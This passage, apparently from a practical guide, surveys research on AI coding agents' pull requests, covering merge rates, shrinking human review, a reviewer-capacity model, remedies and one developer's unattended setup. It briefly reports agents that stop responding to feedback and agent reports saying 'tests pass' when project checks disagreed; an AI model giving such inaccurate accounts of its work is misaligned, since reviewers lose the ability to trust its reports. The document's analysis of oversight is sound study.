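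The harness can fill in most of the table from its log, and the agent's handover note can supply the reasons. A link to the full log helps the reviewer check details, but the log is too long to replace a summary.

### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

The main source of evidence is AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced in July 2025 in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. It then contained 456,535 pull requests from five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 61,453 repositories. Li and colleagues identified the pull requests by searching for traces such as a bot's account name or a branch name starting with `codex/`. Codex accounted for 90% of the pull requests, although it had been available for only about five weeks.

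One study compared 7,122 pull requests by agents with 6,628 by people in the same repositories, all with more than 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). The projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. They reviewed and merged Codex's faster than people's, which could mean that the changes were simpler or that reviewers looked less carefully. One developer submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, nearly as many as the 176 they had written themselves in three years.

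The dataset later grew to 932,791 pull requests. Most follow-up studies use a subset of about 33,600 from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Codex still opened most of the pull requests in this subset (21,799), while Claude Code opened only 459.

How often projects accept an agent's pull requests depends on the task. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), projects accepted maintenance work, such as documentation and build settings, more often than changes to what the software does, across agents. They accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests overall and 92% of those for documentation. Copilot had the lowest overall acceptance rate, at 45%.

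But *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives Copilot an acceptance rate of 68%, based on a filtered set of 2,194 of its pull requests. Filtering can make that much difference. If a project has merged 45 of 100 pull requests, closed 21 and left 34 open, the acceptance rate is 45% with the open ones included and 68% without them. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), for example, leaves out open pull requests. Anyone comparing two published rates should first check which pull requests each one includes.

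*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes, so about 46% of the total were merged as submitted. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a later version of the study found that human-written pull requests by the same developers did better in the same projects.

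### Speed and silence

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham et al., 2026) found that projects merged 28.3% of agent pull requests within a minute. It also measured how often agents stopped responding, defined as a rejected pull request with human feedback and no new commit for more than 14 days afterwards.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged within a minute | Silent after feedback, among rejected |
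|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 42.9% | 10.0% |
| Copilot | 5,017 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude | 523 | 2.9% | 3.1% |

The differences in speed probably reflect how the products work more than the quality of the code. Codex can show its changes to the user before the user opens a pull request, so the user may have read them carefully even if the merge comes seconds later. Copilot opens a draft pull request itself, and the user reads the changes afterwards.

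An event-driven agent responds to a comment only if the comment triggers it, so Codex may have left some comments unanswered because it never received them. The overall rate of 3.8% is low, but it excludes pull requests that are still open, and a new commit may not address the reviewer's point. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) describes agents that misunderstood explicit requests even after several rounds of feedback.

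*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent pull requests in the subset, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with an AI had no review or comment from anyone else. People may have read the changes without commenting, so the 61% and 79% figures are upper limits on how much was merged unread.

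### What a merge rate can show

A merge rate shows how often people accepted an agent's work on the tasks they chose to give it, in the projects where they used it. It helps a team track its own agent on similar tasks, but it is weak evidence about which agent is better because people choose which tasks each agent gets.

Suppose two equally good agents each get 90% of their documentation tasks and 60% of their new features merged. One team gives its agent 80 documentation tasks and 20 features, so its merge rate is 84%. Another team does the reverse and gets 66%. Comparing rates within each type of task removes this 18-point gap, but it doesn't correct for people keeping the hardest features for themselves. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev also doesn't record whether an agent worked alone or with a person guiding it.

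Whether a pull request was merged or rejected can be a misleading measure of the agent's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 49 merged pull requests by Copilot and found that reviewers had added their own commits to 16 of them. It also found that only 36% of 353 rejected pull requests showed signs of a technical failure by the agent. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33% had too little evidence to determine the cause.

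A merge also doesn't show that the code works. A rising merge rate could mean that the code is better or that reviewers are less careful. In the habituation study described earlier, reviewers approved more agent work while commenting less.

### Twice the pull requests, with the same reviewers

The best long-term evidence on review comes from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

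Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46, though other methods gave smaller effects. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work to meet the target.

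The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review and 39 had a comment from a person. By April 2026, the 100 had grown to 310. About 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many as at the start, and 65 had a comment from a person.

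He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%. With twice the output, that means each developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to between six and seven. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and a design that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

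Pull requests labelled as AI-written also waited about 15% longer for a first human review than others of similar size by the same author, and then took about 20% longer to merge or close. The company caught up by carefully reviewing a smaller share of its changes, not by making careful review faster.

Most of this work came from developers using Cursor and Claude Code, and the company introduced its own agents only near the end. The study therefore shows what happens when code arrives faster than people can review it, but not whether unattended runs produce worse code. It also covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets. The pattern also appears in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of 224 organisations with AI projects, which found less human review where there were more signs of automation.

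### From code to releases

Merged code can increase much more than finished software does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete, interactive agents and background agents together raised the number of commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

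Background agents alone added pull requests equal to 72% of a developer's earlier output. They can't publish a release themselves, so the 30% figure for releases comes from autocomplete and interactive agents. The effect of background agents on releases is unknown.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code can raise the next stage's output by at most a factor of

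(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage supplies 1% more, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the limit is a factor of 1.26, so a team with unlimited code would finish only 26% more at the next stage until it had more time for review.

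The study didn't time any reviews, so the bottleneck is inferred from the pattern. Slow decisions about what to release could also explain the pattern, and the data cover only public repositories. Still, the pattern fits what happened at He and colleagues' company.

### How many agents one person can review

Suppose a team has 20 agents that each return three changes a day, or 60 in total. If each review takes 15 minutes, one person can review 32 changes in an eight-hour day. The backlog grows by 28 a day and reaches 140 after a five-day week. A change added to the end of the queue then waits more than four working days for review, while other people keep changing the code it depends on.

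In general, if *N* agents each return *c* changes a day, a reviewer has *H* minutes a day and each review takes *t* minutes, the backlog grows each day by

*N* × *c* − *H*/*t*.

The reviewer in the example can keep up with ten agents. With only three hours a day for reviews, they could handle at most four.

Rework makes the review backlog grow faster. If the reviewer sends back a quarter of the changes each time, and each new version takes another 15 minutes to review, a change needs 1.33 reviews on average. The day's 60 changes then need 80 reviews, which take 20 hours. One reviewer finishes 24 changes in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 36.

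### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Example | Reviewer's time per day | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer runs | 10 agents instead of 20 | 7.5 hours | Half the output |
| Smaller changes | Each change split in two | 18 hours | Time spent on the extra reviews |
| Automated first review | Human review falls from 15 to 8 minutes | 8 hours | Some human scrutiny |
| Sampling by risk | 15 risky changes at 25 minutes, 15 others at 7 | 8 hours | Human review of 30 changes |

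Running fewer agents is the safest choice, and the team may lose less than it seems, since a change is no use until someone reviews it. The harness can enforce a limit by starting no new work when, say, 30 pull requests are waiting for review. It should still let agents respond to feedback, because that helps shorten the queue.

Splitting changes can take more time than it saves. The 18-hour total is based on 3 minutes of reading the request and 12 minutes of reading code per review, so halving the code leaves 9 minutes per review, not 7.5. But smaller changes are easier to get right, and a rejection wastes less work. In the example with rework, splitting takes the same total time as not splitting if it reduces the share of changes sent back from 25% to 10%. Some changes, such as replacing a payment library, are hard to divide safely.

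Automated first review works best for faults that a second model can find in the code itself. Developers still have to deal with its mistakes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes developers questioning agents' claims and pointing out that a supposed problem was already fixed. The reviewing agent also needs the original request, or it can't detect when well-written code solves the wrong problem. If people start approving whatever the agent has passed, it will have replaced human review without the team deciding that it should.

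Reviewers who sample by risk concentrate on the changes that could do the most harm, such as those to payments, permissions or stored data. Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which pull requests would need the most reviews and comments, mainly from their size and the files they changed. Reading the 20% it ranked highest would catch 69% of the pull requests that needed the most review. But the model predicts review effort rather than harm, so a one-line mistake that nobody noticed would count as low-effort in its training data.

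The team should therefore set the risk rules itself and read a random sample of the low-risk changes. But even if the reviewer reads 15 of these a day and finds no faults in a week's 75, up to about 4% of low-risk changes could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level, or up to six of the 150 that nobody read.

For most teams, the sensible order is to reduce the number of runs until the queue stops growing, then add automated review, and leave changes unread only if they are easy to undo.

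### Eight repositories over five months

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a software developer's setup that combines several of these remedies. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude Code session that works on eight of his repositories. One agent builds a list of tasks and gives each task to another agent with a fresh copy of the code. Repairs to the main branch come first, then pull requests with failing checks or feedback from him, and then new issues.

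Before opening a pull request, the agent sends its changes to a separate model that doesn't see its reasoning, and fixes whatever that model finds until the model reports no issues. The pull request goes to Holloran for review only once all the automated checks pass. He found that "tests pass" in an agent's report wasn't enough, because the project's checks sometimes contradicted it. The agents work under their own account, which can't approve or merge anything.

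Each pull request has a comment listing the checks, the number of automated review rounds, and any findings the agent skipped and why. Holloran reads the skipped findings first. Decisions that only he can make go into a separate file, each with an identifier that the agents can refer to.

In November, one run opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 within a few hours. He doesn't report his review times, but reading those 33 at 15 minutes each would take more than eight hours, so he was probably much faster than the reviewer in the capacity example. Some of the changes may have been small, he may have known the code well, or he may have read less thoroughly.

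The account usefully describes a working setup, but it can't show how well such setups work in general. Holloran chose the tasks, owns the repositories and judged the results himself. He gives no total number of pull requests, no count of faults found after merging, and no comparison with the months before. The 36 pull requests come from a single run whose volume surprised him, and some of the work came from improvements the agents themselves suggested. A team that wants to copy the setup should record its review times and later faults from the start, because a high merge count alone wouldn't show whether the reviews were catching faults.
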